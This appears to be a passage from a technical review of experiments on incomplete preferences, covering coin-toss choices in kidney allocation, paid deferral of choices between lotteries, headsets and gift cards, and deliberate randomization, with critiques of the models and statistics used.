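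In the first of two studies, 62 people answered 15 questions with the coin available, and 60 others (the forced group) answered the same questions without it. The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers (30%). If they were indifferent in those cases, splitting the coin answers evenly between the two patients should reproduce the forced group's results. But the more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the forced group's votes and only 77% of the first group's after the even split. Ignoring the coin answers gave 89%. To match the forced group, about 71% of the coin answers would have had to go to the more popular patient, which suggests that many people who chose the coin leaned towards that patient.

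On one question, 35 of the 62 people who could choose a coin toss did so, although 54 of the 60 who had to pick a patient picked the same one. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most preferred to toss a coin when they could. They probably could rank these patients but thought the difference too small to decide who gets a kidney.

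The second study compared five possible reasons for choosing the coin. It had 132 participants with access to the coin and 132 without, and each of them judged 40 pairs of patients. Every model gives a score S to each of the three answers, and the probability of answer r is

P(r) = e^S_r / (e^S_0 + e^S_1 + e^S_2),

where S_0 is the score for the coin and S_1 and S_2 are the scores for the two patients. In the table, u(i) is the value of giving the kidney to patient i, which is a weighted sum of the patient's three features. The part that comes from feature n is u_n(i), and λ is a threshold that differs from person to person. The last column covers the 106 people who chose the coin at least once, and gives the number whose answers each model predicted best.

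| Reason for choosing the coin | Score for patient i over patient j | Score for the coin | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | u(i) − u(j) | λ | 29 |
| The patients are too different | u(i) − u(j) | 2 × abs(u(i) − u(j)) − λ | 11 |
| Neither patient is deserving enough | u(i) | λ | 8 |
| Both patients are very deserving | u(i) | 2 × min(u(i), u(j)) − λ | 22 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | smallest of u_n(i) − u_n(j) | λ | 0 |

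A small neural network did best for another 30 people, and simpler models without a reason for indecision did best for the remaining six. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that no single explanation fits everyone. But the models were hard to tell apart. The researchers fitted each model to 20 of a person's answers and tested it on the other 20. For the typical participant, the "too similar" model gave the observed answers an average probability of about 43%, compared with 39% for the "every feature" model and 33% for guessing. With so few answers per person, dividing them differently could easily change which model came first.

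McElfresh and colleagues also fitted the models to the forced group, assuming that people who would have chosen the coin either reconsider until they favour one patient or pick at random. The "too similar" and "too different" models predicted these answers equally well, even though they attribute indecision to opposite causes, so the forced answers contain little information about why people are undecided.

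Both models beat a standard choice model, and McElfresh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models describe people's decisions more accurately. Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers set up the scores. The weights on a patient's features could not exceed 1 in size, and both models score each patient by the difference u(i) − u(j), which doubles the gap between the two patients' scores. They can therefore represent firmer preferences than a model that scores each patient separately.

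None of this could show that people's preferences are incomplete, because McElfresh and colleagues assume that they are complete. They define completeness as a person always giving exactly one of the three answers, which is weaker than the economists' definition. But they also assume that each person has a single utility function that can rank all the patients, and they attribute indecision to other considerations.

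The "every feature" model comes closest to a preferential gap and fitted worst, but it is an extreme version of the idea. If a patient falls short on one feature by more than the threshold, no advantage on the others can make up for it. The job seeker with two weightings, by contrast, would accept much less leisure for a large enough raise. A fairer test would model each person as having several weightings of age, drinking and dependants, and predict a coin toss when the weightings disagree.

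Researchers could also offer reasons for indecision as answers. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave language models statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information" instead of a coin flip, but the models rarely chose any of them.

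## Putting off a choice at a cost

Saying "I don't know" usually costs nothing, so people can say it for many reasons. A stricter test charges them for deferral, which means postponing or avoiding a choice that they could make now. Someone who is indifferent between two options loses nothing by taking either at once, so they have no reason to pay to wait. Someone who prefers one of them should simply take it. For a person with a single utility function u, waiting and then choosing between A and B is worth

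max(u(A), u(B)) − c,

where c is the cost of waiting. Choosing now is worth the same without the cost. Paid deferral therefore rules out plain indifference, provided the person knows their own ranking, expects it to stay the same and doesn't mind the act of choosing.

Paid deferral is harder to interpret because being unable to rank two options does not by itself give someone a reason to pay. The job seeker with two weightings of salary and leisure cannot rank the two jobs, but whichever job they end up with after waiting, they could have had it now without the fee. They will pay only if they hope to settle on a weighting in the meantime or if they find the choice unpleasant. The test therefore relies on the extra assumption that people who cannot rank two options want to wait, and people who refuse to pay may still have preferential gaps.

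### Conflict and the option not to choose

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, repeat a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia. He found two attractive ones, had trouble deciding between them and left with neither, although he would happily have bought one if the shop had not had the other. A fixed, complete ranking cannot produce this behaviour, because an encyclopedia that ranks above buying nothing still does so when a second one is available.

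*Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) reports several studies in which people became more likely to defer the choice, look for other options or take the default when the experimenters enlarged or improved the set on offer. Tversky and Shafir attribute this to conflict between the options. In one comparison, people more often declined to choose when each option had some advantage over the other than when only one did.

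In *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option*, Dhar (1997) found that people also defer more often when the options are close in attractiveness. He argues that people who are unsure of their preferences hesitate to commit when the difference is small because it could still reverse. The size of the difference mattered less after participants had practised trading off the options' features against money. Practice should not have this effect on people who already know exactly how they rank the options, so at least some of the hesitation probably came from trade-offs that people had not yet worked out.

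A shopper who declines to buy keeps their money and can look elsewhere, so declining is often sensible even for someone with complete preferences. Economists have tried to remove these reasons for declining by charging people to delay a choice and making them choose from the same options later.

### Postponing a choice between a lottery and cash

The first such test comes from Eric Danan's doctoral research. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, assumes that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if they strictly prefer postponing the choice to committing to either option now. He and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited participants for two sessions, a week apart. Each problem offered a sure gain and a lottery with an even chance of either of two gains. Participants could commit to one of these options in the first session or keep both open until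 the second.

Participants earned a small bonus if they committed to either option, but not if they postponed the choice. The researchers counted a pair as unresolved if the participant preferred postponing to taking the lottery with the bonus, and also to taking the cash with the bonus. They then drew one problem at random to determine the participant's payment.

Varying the sure amount turns these answers into a range. Suppose the lottery pays £5 or £15. A participant chooses the lottery when the sure amount is £7 or less, chooses the cash when it is £10 or more, and postpones at £8 and £9. The unresolved range begins between £7 and £8 and ends between £9 and £10. Karni and Vierø use the width of this kind of range to measure incompleteness. Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a similar design in *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*. People can defer some of the choices in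 a list, which lets the experimenter estimate a range of utilities instead of a single value.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Their measure of incompleteness was statistically distinguishable from zero and stable across lotteries with different levels of risk. The range over which preferences are incomplete could still be quite narrow.

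### Choosing between headsets

Costa-Gomes and colleagues wanted to know whether people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five headsets, which had similar prices but different features. One, for example, was wireless but came from a lesser-known brand. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. The forced group had to pick a headset each time, while the unforced group could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

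At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each participant, who then had to choose a headset from it. One in four participants won the headset. Winners who had deferred at that menu paid a small fee, and winners who switched from one headset to another paid a larger fee.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | £7 | £8 |
| Fee for deferring | £1 | £0.50 |
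| Fee for switching | £4 | £6 |
| Chance to try the headsets before the final choice | Yes | No |
| Fully consistent, forced group | 55% | 60% |
| Fully consistent, unforced group | 69% | 74% |

A person is "fully consistent" if a single ranking of the headsets can explain all their picks, ignoring deferrals. In the two experiments combined, 57% of the 128 people in the forced group were fully consistent, compared with 71% of the 154 in the unforced group (p = 0.018). The difference was not significant in either experiment alone. People in both groups were close to consistent. Removing an average of 0.88 picks per person in the forced group and 0.65 in the unforced group would be enough to make the rest fit one ranking. In a further experiment with pairs of lotteries, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the groups.

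About a third of the unforced group deferred at least once, and these people did so at nearly half of the menus. They scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, with statements such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision". Among the third of participants with the highest scores, 47% of those forced to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. Among the third with the lowest scores, the figures were 70% and 72%. So forcing a choice reduced consistency mainly among people who describe themselves as indecisive.

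Costa-Gomes and colleagues then tried to explain the picks and deferrals together by comparing ordinary utility maximization with a model called dominant choice. In this model, a person with incomplete preferences picks a headset only if they prefer it to everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. One participant picked headset v over w and y, and picked z over w and y, but deferred when the menu contained only v and z. This person also deferred when all four were available, as dominant choice implies.

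For 81% of the participants who deferred, dominant choice explained their decisions better than utility maximization did. This is weak evidence, because utility maximization never predicts a deferral, so every deferral is an error for that model. Dominant choice perfectly fitted 30% of those who deferred, which is stronger evidence. But it also perfectly fits anyone who defers at every menu, by treating them as unable to rank any two headsets. Eight participants deferred at every menu or all but one or two, and they could account for up to half of the perfect fits.

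### Selecting several items or none

A participant who picks one headset might be indifferent between it and another. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, separates this case from indecision by letting people select more than one item. As he describes in an earlier version of the study, *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (2021), the items were six bundles of two £10 gift cards. Participants saw 50 menus of two, three or four bundles. One group of 138 had to select at least one bundle from each menu, and another group of 135 could also select none. Everyone received a bundle from one randomly drawn menu, under the following rules:

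- If they had selected everything on the menu, they received a random bundle and £2.40.
- If they had selected some of the bundles, they now chose one. They received £2.40 if it was among those they had selected and £1.20 if it was not.
- If they had selected nothing, they now chose any bundle and received £2.10.

Someone who is indifferent between all the bundles doesn't mind getting a random one, so they lose nothing by selecting them all. Someone with a favourite would risk getting a different bundle. Someone who cannot rank the bundles might prefer to pay 30p and decide later, but Gerasimou acknowledges that they might also select everything and accept a random bundle. Selecting nothing is therefore stronger evidence against indifference than selecting everything is for it.

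The rules work best on two-item menus. On a larger menu, a person torn between two bundles can postpone the choice without a penalty by selecting both and leaving out a third. This may be why people selected nothing on 12% of the two-item menus but only 7% of the three-item menus and 4% of the four-item menus. Adding an item to a partial selection never carries a penalty either, so a selection of two out of four could include one that the person likes less.

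| Selection from menus of two | Forced group | Unforced group |
|---|---|---|
| One bundle | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| Both bundles | 16.2% | 13.5% |
| Neither | not allowed | 12.0% |

If the two groups had similar tastes, people would otherwise have selected a single bundle in about three-quarters of these deferrals and both bundles in the rest. So when people who would rather wait have to choose, most appear to state a definite preference, and a smaller number look indifferent.

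Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with three models. Under utility maximization, which allows ties, the person selects all the bundles tied for best. Dominant choice works as it did in the headset study, but also allows ties. Under undominated choice, a person with incomplete preferences selects every bundle that no other bundle on the menu beats. Faced with jobs A and B, the job seeker would select neither under dominant choice and both under undominated choice.

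| Best model, with at most five mistakes in 50 decisions | Forced group | Unforced group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 44% | 22% | 33% |
| Undominated choice | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| Dominant choice | 0% | 27% | 14% |
| None of these | 44% | 45% | 45% |

The 2026 version reports that, across both groups, utility maximization best fit 33% of participants and one of the two models with incomplete preferences best fit 22%. But the share of people who appear to have complete preferences depends heavily on which answers the experimenter accepts. In the forced group, utility maximization was the better explanation for 61 people and incomplete preferences for 16. In the unforced group, the numbers were 30 and 44.

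It also depends on how many mistakes the analyst tolerates. The 2022 version covered only the forced group and described 72% of that group as approximately maximizing utility, but it allowed up to 15 mistakes.

Of the 37 people best described by the dominant choice model, 30 had preferences that included ties as well as gaps. So people seem to use the two answers differently, at least as a group. The labels for individuals are less reliable. When Gerasimou split each person's decisions into the first 25 and the last 25 and fitted the models again, only 15 of the 74 people in the unforced group whom a model had explained well kept the same best model in both halves. Another 17 went from a model with incomplete preferences to utility maximization, which could mean that they worked out their preferences along the way, but eight moved in the opposite direction.

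### Other reasons to wait

**Expecting to learn more.** Waiting has a value for anyone who may see things differently later, even if their preferences are complete at every moment. Suppose a participant in Danan and Ziegelmeyer's experiment values the lottery at £8.50 today and expects this value to shift over the week, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of £1. If s is the sure amount and X is next week's value of the lottery, the option to choose later is worth

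E[max(X, s)] − max(E[X], s).

At s = £8.50 this comes to about 40p. If the bonus for committing were 10p, the participant would postpone whenever the sure amount was between about £7.60 and £9.40. An experimenter would record an unresolved range £1.80 wide, even though the participant can rank every pair today and will be able to do so next week. Danan assumes that this uncertainty about one's own tastes is a form of indecisiveness, so he would not see the result as an error, but it would be an error to someone who uses "incomplete" only for conflicts that further thought cannot settle.

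Costa-Gomes and colleagues take up a related distinction by the economist Amartya Sen, between "tentative" incomplete preferences, which come from limited information, and "assertive" ones, which come from unresolved conflicts of value. In their second experiment, people could not try the headsets, yet they deferred about as often as in the first (at an average of 4.8 menus, compared with 3.8). This suggests that they were not mainly paying for information about the product. However, the researchers also halved the fee for deferring and raised the fee for switching, which made waiting more attractive. A person who picks a headset and later changes their mind loses at most the switching fee. In the first experiment, deferring could therefore be worth its fee for someone with at least a one in four chance of changing their mind, while in the second a one in twelve chance was enough. Dohmen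 and Gerasimou (2025) address learning more directly by repeating the same choices between lotteries.

**Enjoying the freedom to choose.** Some people may pay to keep their options open simply because they like choosing. *The Value of Choice*, a survey experiment with a large German sample, offered people either a preselected lottery or a further choice between two others. On average, people would have paid to avoid the further choice, but an estimated 41% placed a positive value on it. A liking for choice is therefore unlikely to make most people defer, but it could make a minority do so. That could be enough to explain the deferrals in the headset study, where only about a third of the unforced group ever deferred.

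**Disliking every option.** Dhar and Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, describe deferral as depending on both how easy it is to pick the best option and how attractive that option is. In an experiment in Su's *Decide To Defer* (2023), a low average value of the options predicted deferral better than their similarity did. *Rejectable Choice Sets* provides one reason for this, which is that being able to choose nothing leads people to ask whether each option is acceptable, as well as which is best.

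This explanation should not apply to the headset and gift-card studies, because deferring didn't get anyone out of choosing from the same menu later. But participants may not have seen it that way. The first headset experiment included menus with a single headset, where there was nothing to decide and deferring could only cost money. Of the 147 people in the unforced group who had passed a quiz on the rules, 58 (about 39%) deferred at one or more of these menus. They did so for some reason other than indecision between headsets, perhaps dislike, confusion or habit. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis and report that the results hold with them included. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so the researchers could not identify such people there.

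In the headset study, the number of items on the menu made almost no difference to how often people deferred, and in the gift-card study people deferred less often on larger menus. Neither result fits the idea that people defer because large menus overwhelm them, since deferral should then rise with the number of items.

It seems that people usually tried to decide before they deferred. Deferrals made to save effort should have been quick, but those on menus of four took 12.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.0 seconds for selecting a single bundle. The expected fee was low enough that a person with complete preferences might gladly have paid it to avoid comparing four bundles. Fees applied only to one randomly drawn menu, and in the headset study only to winners, so deferring once cost about half a penny on average in the second headset experiment (50p × 1/4 × 1/26) and 0.6p in the gift-card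 study.

### Why consistency rises when people can defer

People may look more consistent only because they have skipped the decisions on which they would have contradicted themselves. Suppose someone likes A and B better than C but has no settled view of A against B, and picks between those two at random when forced. An experimenter offers them four menus: A and B, A and C, B and C, and all three. Their picks fit a single strict ranking only if they choose the same option from the first and last menus, which happens half the time. If they defer when offered just A and B, their remaining picks always fit a ranking, even though their preferences are the same.

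A common correction, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed, subtracts the share of random choosers who would pass the same test on the same menus. The table applies it to this example.

| Menus where the person picks | Person passes | Random chooser passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| All except A and B | 100% | 42% | 58 points |
| Only A and C, B and C | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

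Deferring once raises the corrected score from 25 to 58, while deferring at both difficult menus lowers it to zero. The correction uses a baseline of random choice, which is unaffected by how hard a menu is. It therefore accounts for the number and arrangement of the remaining menus, but not for people skipping the menus they find hardest.

In the headset study, the correction leaves the forced group's score at 57.0% and lowers the unforced group's from 71% to 60.9%. This shrinks the gap from 14 points to four, which could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. Some of the original gap also came from early mistakes. Excluding each person's first five decisions reduces the uncorrected gap to eight points, because the forced group in particular became more consistent with practice.

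The gift-card study provides stronger evidence, because someone choosing at random would almost never pass a test with so many menus. In the forced group, 4% were perfectly consistent, compared with 13% of the unforced group (p = 0.007), and the correction changes neither figure. Nearly all of the difference came from people who deferred. Of these 69 people, 14 were perfectly consistent, compared with 3 of the 66 who could have deferred but never did. This fits the idea that deferral removes the hardest decisions, but careful people might also be both more consistent and more willing to wait.

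An experimenter could separate these explanations by having each person go through the menus twice, once with the option to defer and once without, and comparing the two sets of picks only on menus where the person did not defer. If the picks made without the option to defer are just as consistent on those menus, deferral has only filtered out the difficult cases. Nielsen and Rigotti made a similar comparison using "I don't know" instead of paid deferral, and filtering seemed to explain only a small part of the difference.

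## Choosing a coin toss and paying for it

People who cannot decide sometimes leave the choice to chance, which researchers call deliberate randomization. A coin toss settles the choice at once and gives no new information about the options, so someone who pays for one is not paying for time to learn more, as someone who defers might be.

### Why a coin toss should not be worth a fee

Under expected utility theory, nobody strictly prefers a coin toss to both of the options it decides between. If a chance device gives A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected utility is

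p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B).

The expected utility of a coin toss between A and B is a weighted average of their utilities, so it cannot exceed the higher one. Someone who prefers A loses by giving B a chance, and someone who is indifferent gains nothing, so neither should pay anything for the toss.

Incomplete preferences alone do not give someone a reason to pay for a coin toss. The job seeker's job A scores 56 on one weighting and 44 on the other, and job B scores the reverse, so a coin toss between them scores 50 on both. The toss is better than each job on one weighting and worse on the other, so the job seeker cannot rank it against either job.

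A job seeker who cautiously judges every option by its lower score has a reason to choose the coin toss. Each job gets 44 and the toss gets 50, so the toss is worth up to six points. Qiu and Ong use a rule of this kind to explain why undecided people might pay to randomize. But a person who always follows the rule can rank every option, so they behave like someone who has complete preferences and likes to hedge. Such a person can prefer a mixture to both of the options in it. Experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Halevy and colleagues try to distinguish indecision from this complete preference for hedging.

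People may also toss coins because they enjoy chance, want something else to blame if they regret the outcome, or think a coin is fair. *Flipping a Coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2014) cites the economist Mark Machina's example of a mother who would rather give a treat to one of her two children but tosses a coin between them.

### Switching answers to a repeated question

When people are asked the same question several times, they can randomize without a coin by varying their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. A four-sided die determined how many tokens each lottery paid, and 20 tokens were worth a dollar. In one hard question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. In one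 easy question, the first lottery paid 23 or 30, and the second paid 5 on three faces and 31 on the fourth. In a third type of question, one lottery paid at least as much as the other whatever the die showed.

Students first answered ten questions several times each, with the repetitions far apart. Once per question, they could also pay one token to have the computer toss a coin. Later, they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing in advance that the questions would repeat. Only one round counted for payment, so students who varied their answers could not collect winnings from both lotteries.

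| Share of students who did this at least once | One lottery always at least as good | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when repeats were far apart | 6% | 3% | 90% |
| Switched when repeats came in a row | 0% | 6% | 70% |
| Paid for a coin toss | 4% | 8% | 24% |

On each of the four hard questions, between 33% and 48% of students switched when the repeats came in a row. Mistakes would produce this much switching if each student had a firm favourite but accidentally picked the other lottery about 16% of the time. But students knew they were seeing the same question again and usually answered the repeats in about two seconds, so most could have given the same answer. Changing moods could explain switching between distant rounds, but are less likely to explain switching within three answers in a row. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that they cannot rule out preferences that shift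 even between consecutive answers.

Average payoffs differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so students may have switched because the lotteries were close in value rather than because the questions were hard. A better comparison is the choice between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103. No student switched, even though the five-token difference was smaller than in three of the four hard questions. So closeness in value is not enough to make people switch when they can easily see which option is better.

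*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the switching and found that neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain it. The switching was more closely related to conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes. This fits incomplete preferences, but someone who wants to hedge might respond to the same conflicts.

Of 52 students who had switched in consecutive rounds, 41 later said they had done so deliberately. Six said they had changed their minds, and only one reported being indifferent. About 70% of those who switched deliberately mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the lotteries, while roughly one in ten wanted to hand over the decision. One student wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try", which could describe indecision or hedging. Another hoped to "increase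 my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". This was a mistake, because when only one round counts, mixing two lotteries cannot give a better chance of a high payoff than always choosing the better one.

Overall, 29% of students paid for a coin toss at least once. The fee was five cents, and they paid it only if that round out of 61 determined their earnings, so each toss cost less than a tenth of a cent on average. Paying so little is weak evidence of a strong wish to randomize. Still, students probably didn't pay mainly because they enjoy chance. In one question, for example, the first lottery was always at least as good as the second, but never better by more than one token, so people who simply like coin tosses should have bought them there too. Only 4% ever paid for a toss in questions of that type.

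Agranov and Ortoleva found that students also switched when the choices weren't between lotteries. In a smaller experiment, 34% of 47 students switched between two payment schedules, one with more money today and the other with more in two weeks. In another, 42% of 57 students switched between $13 each for themselves and two other people, and $17 for themselves with $27 and $1 for the other two. Raising the stakes tenfold in one of the hard lottery questions made little difference, as 13 of 26 students still switched.

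### Over how wide a range people randomize

Switching shows that people randomize, but it doesn't measure how much better one option has to become before they stop. Agranov and Ortoleva measured this in *Ranges of Randomization* with a list of 19 choices. Each row offered a choice between a lottery, with an even chance of $20 or nothing, and a sure amount that rose from $0 in the first row to $20 in the last. Students entered a number from 0 to 10 in each row to set their chance of getting each option. Entering 5 gave them an even chance of the lottery or the cash, while 0 and 10 guaranteed one of the two. Under expected utility theory, the options can tie in at most one row, so students should enter 0 or 10 in all the others.

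Of the 148 students in the analysis, 72% randomized in more than one row. On average, the range over which they randomized ran from $5.30 to $11.90 and covered about nine rows. If we count only rows in which each option had at least a 40% chance, 53% of students had a range, with an average width of $2.70. Only 21% had no range on this list or on two similar ones.

Noise should matter less as one option becomes clearly better, so it is unlikely to produce ranges this wide. Ordinary caution about risk cannot explain them fully either. A sure $11 is more than the lottery pays on average, and mixing it with the lottery lowers a student's average winnings and adds risk. Yet 73% of the students who had a range on this list extended it above $10. Incomplete preferences and some hedging preferences are both consistent with this.

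The format may have widened the ranges, because a scale from 0 to 10 encourages answers in the middle. Students may also have used the scale to express how sure they were. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes an experiment by Yudistira Permana in which participants could answer "I am not sure what to choose" and receive one of the two options at random. Participants gave this answer less than 10% of the time.

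On ordinary lists, where students had to pick either the lottery or the cash, 51 of them went back and forth between the two. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that these students were randomizing in their heads, since 45 of them (88%) also had ranges on the new lists. But so did 72 of the other 97 students (74%), and that difference is too small to show that most of the inconsistency was deliberate.

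The evidence that people randomize to hedge is inconsistent. One model of hedging predicts that people who randomize more will also tend to overvalue certainty. In the repeated-question experiment, students who switched in consecutive rounds were slightly more likely to violate expected utility in this way (r = 0.22). In the range experiment, students with wider ranges showed slightly less of this bias (r = −0.21).

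Feldman and Rehbeck (2022) let people choose from a wide set of mixtures of two lotteries and added a verification stage to reduce careless answers. Agranov and Ortoleva report in their overview that 95% of participants randomized at least once and that about 45% of all choices were mixtures. People who chose mixtures also tended to vary their answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Exact indifference is unlikely to be this common, but a complete preference that favors hedging could produce the same choices. Halevy and colleagues report that people randomized more when the odds ratio between the lotteries was intermediate. They think this suggests that difficulty and randomization are linked, although the experiment could not isolate the link.

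Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why people choose to randomize. The overview also mentions early results in which the same people liked randomizing between gains and disliked randomizing between losses. Difficulty alone would explain this only if losses were easier to compare than gains.

### University applications and vouchers

Some people seem to randomize even when the decision has lasting consequences. Applicants for certain subjects at German universities had to submit several rankings of universities, any of which could determine their place. Dwenger and colleagues found that 14% of applicants submitted contradictory rankings, even after excluding cases with a possible strategic reason. They estimate that at least 20% of these applicants would have got into a university they liked more if their rankings had been consistent.

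The admission rules were complicated, and Dwenger and colleagues could not rule out that applicants had misunderstood them. The published version, *Flipping a coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2018), includes a survey of applicants that supports the view that they randomized intentionally.

Classroom experiments used much simpler rules. In one, 69 students chose twice between a €19 Starbucks voucher and a pair of vouchers, €14 for Starbucks and €10 for Amazon. The first choice had a 60% chance of counting and the second a 40% chance, and 28% of students gave two different answers. Another 68 students chose only once, and 81% of them took the pair, compared with 64% in the first group's second choice (p = 0.02). If noise alone had caused the switching, these two rates should have been about the same, so some students probably varied their answers on purpose.

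A second experiment used a €19 Amazon voucher and a €19 Starbucks voucher. When students chose twice, 28% gave different answers. When the experimenters listed the same odds as explicit options, 53% chose a lottery. A stable taste for hedging or for chance would have produced the same rate in both formats. The 53% is also hard to interpret, because two of the four options were lotteries and students who were indifferent between the vouchers could have picked any of the four.

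Dwenger and colleagues explain these results by responsibility aversion. People who choose the wrong voucher may feel at fault, but they can blame the coin if a coin toss decided. According to Agranov and Ortoleva, the final questionnaire in the 2018 study supported this explanation for only a small group, while most answers pointed to incomplete preferences.

Responsibility may matter more when a choice affects someone else. The overview by Agranov and Ortoleva describes an experiment in which people could take €7.50 for themselves alone, take €5 each for themselves and another person, or toss a coin. About a third chose the coin, compared with 6% when the choice was between money and a mug for themselves. People who enjoy chance should have tossed the coin in both cases, whereas guilt, fairness or a conflict between values would matter mainly in the first.

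### What people will pay to set the odds

Qiu and Ong put a price on randomization in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split €20 and the other, the receiver, accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. An unfair offer creates a conflict between money and fairness, but the receiver knows exactly what will follow from either answer, so imprecise beliefs cannot make the choice difficult.

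The 50 receivers first gave a yes-or-no answer to every possible offer. They could then set a probability of accepting each offer, and 46 of them chose one between 0% and 100% at least once. For one randomly drawn unequal offer, they also stated the highest fee, up to €2, they would pay to use their chosen probability instead of their yes-or-no answer.

| Chosen chance of accepting | Receivers | Willing to pay | Median price |
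|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 19 | 1 | Not willing to use the odds |
| 10% to 30% | 12 | 8 | €0.30 |
| 40% to 60% | 7 | 7 | €1.00 |
| 70% to 90% | 12 | 5 | €0 |

Only seven receivers chose odds near one half, so the median of €1.00 is a rough estimate. Willingness to pay is clearer among all 31 receivers who chose to randomize, 20 of whom would pay for it. These fees were also far larger than the five cents in the coin-toss experiment, so indifference is a much less likely explanation.

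Qiu and Ong attribute the higher price near even odds to indecision, since their model implies that the conflict between money and fairness is strongest there. But some receivers may have wanted to punish the proposer more for a lower offer. Someone offered €6 might think that certain rejection is too harsh and certain acceptance too lenient, and prefer a 40% chance of rejection to either. This person could have a complete ranking of the possible odds and still pay to use their favourite. They would probably also pay most when their favourite is close to 50%, because those odds are furthest from certain acceptance or rejection.

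## Telling incomplete preferences from a wish to hedge

A hedging preference is a complete preference that favours mixtures. For example, a receiver's favourite response to an unfair offer might be a 40% chance of rejecting it. Economists call such preferences convex, meaning that if A and B are both at least as good as C, so is any mixture of A and B. A mixture of two tied options is never worse than either, and it can be strictly better.

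Hedging is appealing when the odds are unknown. For example, a bettor who can win a prize by guessing which of two shapes is larger might think the left one has anywhere from a 40% to a 60% chance of being larger. In the maxmin expected utility model, the bettor judges each option by its worst expected result over that range.

| Option | Chance of winning if left is larger | Chance of winning if right is larger | Lowest overall chance |
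|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on left | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Bet on right | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Coin toss between the bets | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets wins half the time whichever shape is larger. A maxmin bettor can rank all three options and strictly prefers the toss. A bettor who follows Bewley's model and has the same range of beliefs cannot rank the two bets, but might toss the same coin just to get the decision over with.

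The toss works as a hedge only if the bettor considers the coin and the shapes together. If the bettor considers only the chosen bet after the coin lands, the lowest chance of winning is 40% again. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) has a separate axiom for people who are neutral towards randomizing in advance.

No experiment can completely separate hedging from indecision. Agranov and Ortoleva note that theorists have derived the same model of cautious choice both from complete preferences and from incomplete preferences that people complete by following a rule. But an experimenter can work out what people with complete preferences and a wish to hedge could choose, and look for choices outside that set.

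### Bets on an urn of unknown composition

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, asked students to choose between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour won €15. Students knew how many winning balls Urn A held, and this number changed by five from each of the 21 rows to the next. Neither they nor the experimenters knew the number in Urn B. In every row students could also answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair chance device picked the urn.

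Someone who maximizes expected utility assigns Urn B a single chance of winning. Urn A can match that chance in at most one row, so this person should claim indifference no more than once. The same is true of a maxmin bettor. If Urn B wins at least 40% of the time and Urn A wins 50% of the time, an even mixture wins at least 45% of the time, which is halfway between the two, so mixing has no benefit. Maxmin preferences satisfy certainty independence, which means that mixing two options with the same known lottery never changes which is better.

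Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the 55 students for making a plainly inferior choice in the first or last row. Of the remaining 35, 48% claimed indifference at least twice, and more than a third did so at least three times.

To check for mistakes, Cettolin and Riedl gave another group a sure €7.50 in place of Urn B. In this group, 90% claimed indifference at most once, so carelessness probably does not explain the first result. However, the comparison may depend on the format, since students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment often randomized between a lottery and cash when they could set the odds themselves. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people randomize less when the option to do so is not neutrally worded or offers only even odds.

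A third group could win €20 from Urn B but still €15 from Urn A. If a student thinks Urn B wins 33% to 47% of the time and values money in proportion to its amount, the higher prize should make the student undecided in the 45–60% rows instead of the 35–45% rows. Students claimed indifference more often at 55% and 60% (p = 0.04 and 0.05), but with one test per row, about one such result could occur by chance. Even a real shift would not rule out hedging, because a better prize also makes Urn B more attractive to people who hedge.

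*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version of the study, describes about half the participants' choices as inconsistent with completeness and certainty independence together. Either assumption could be the one that fails. For example, a student may think Urn B holds either 20 or 80 winning balls, and value each option at the harmonic mean of its two possible chances of winning. This average gives more weight to the worse case, so Urn B is worth as much as a known 2 / (1/0.2 + 1/0.8) = 32% chance of winning.

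| Known chance in Urn A | Value of Urn A | Value of Urn B | Value of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 32% | 31.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 32% | 34.4% |
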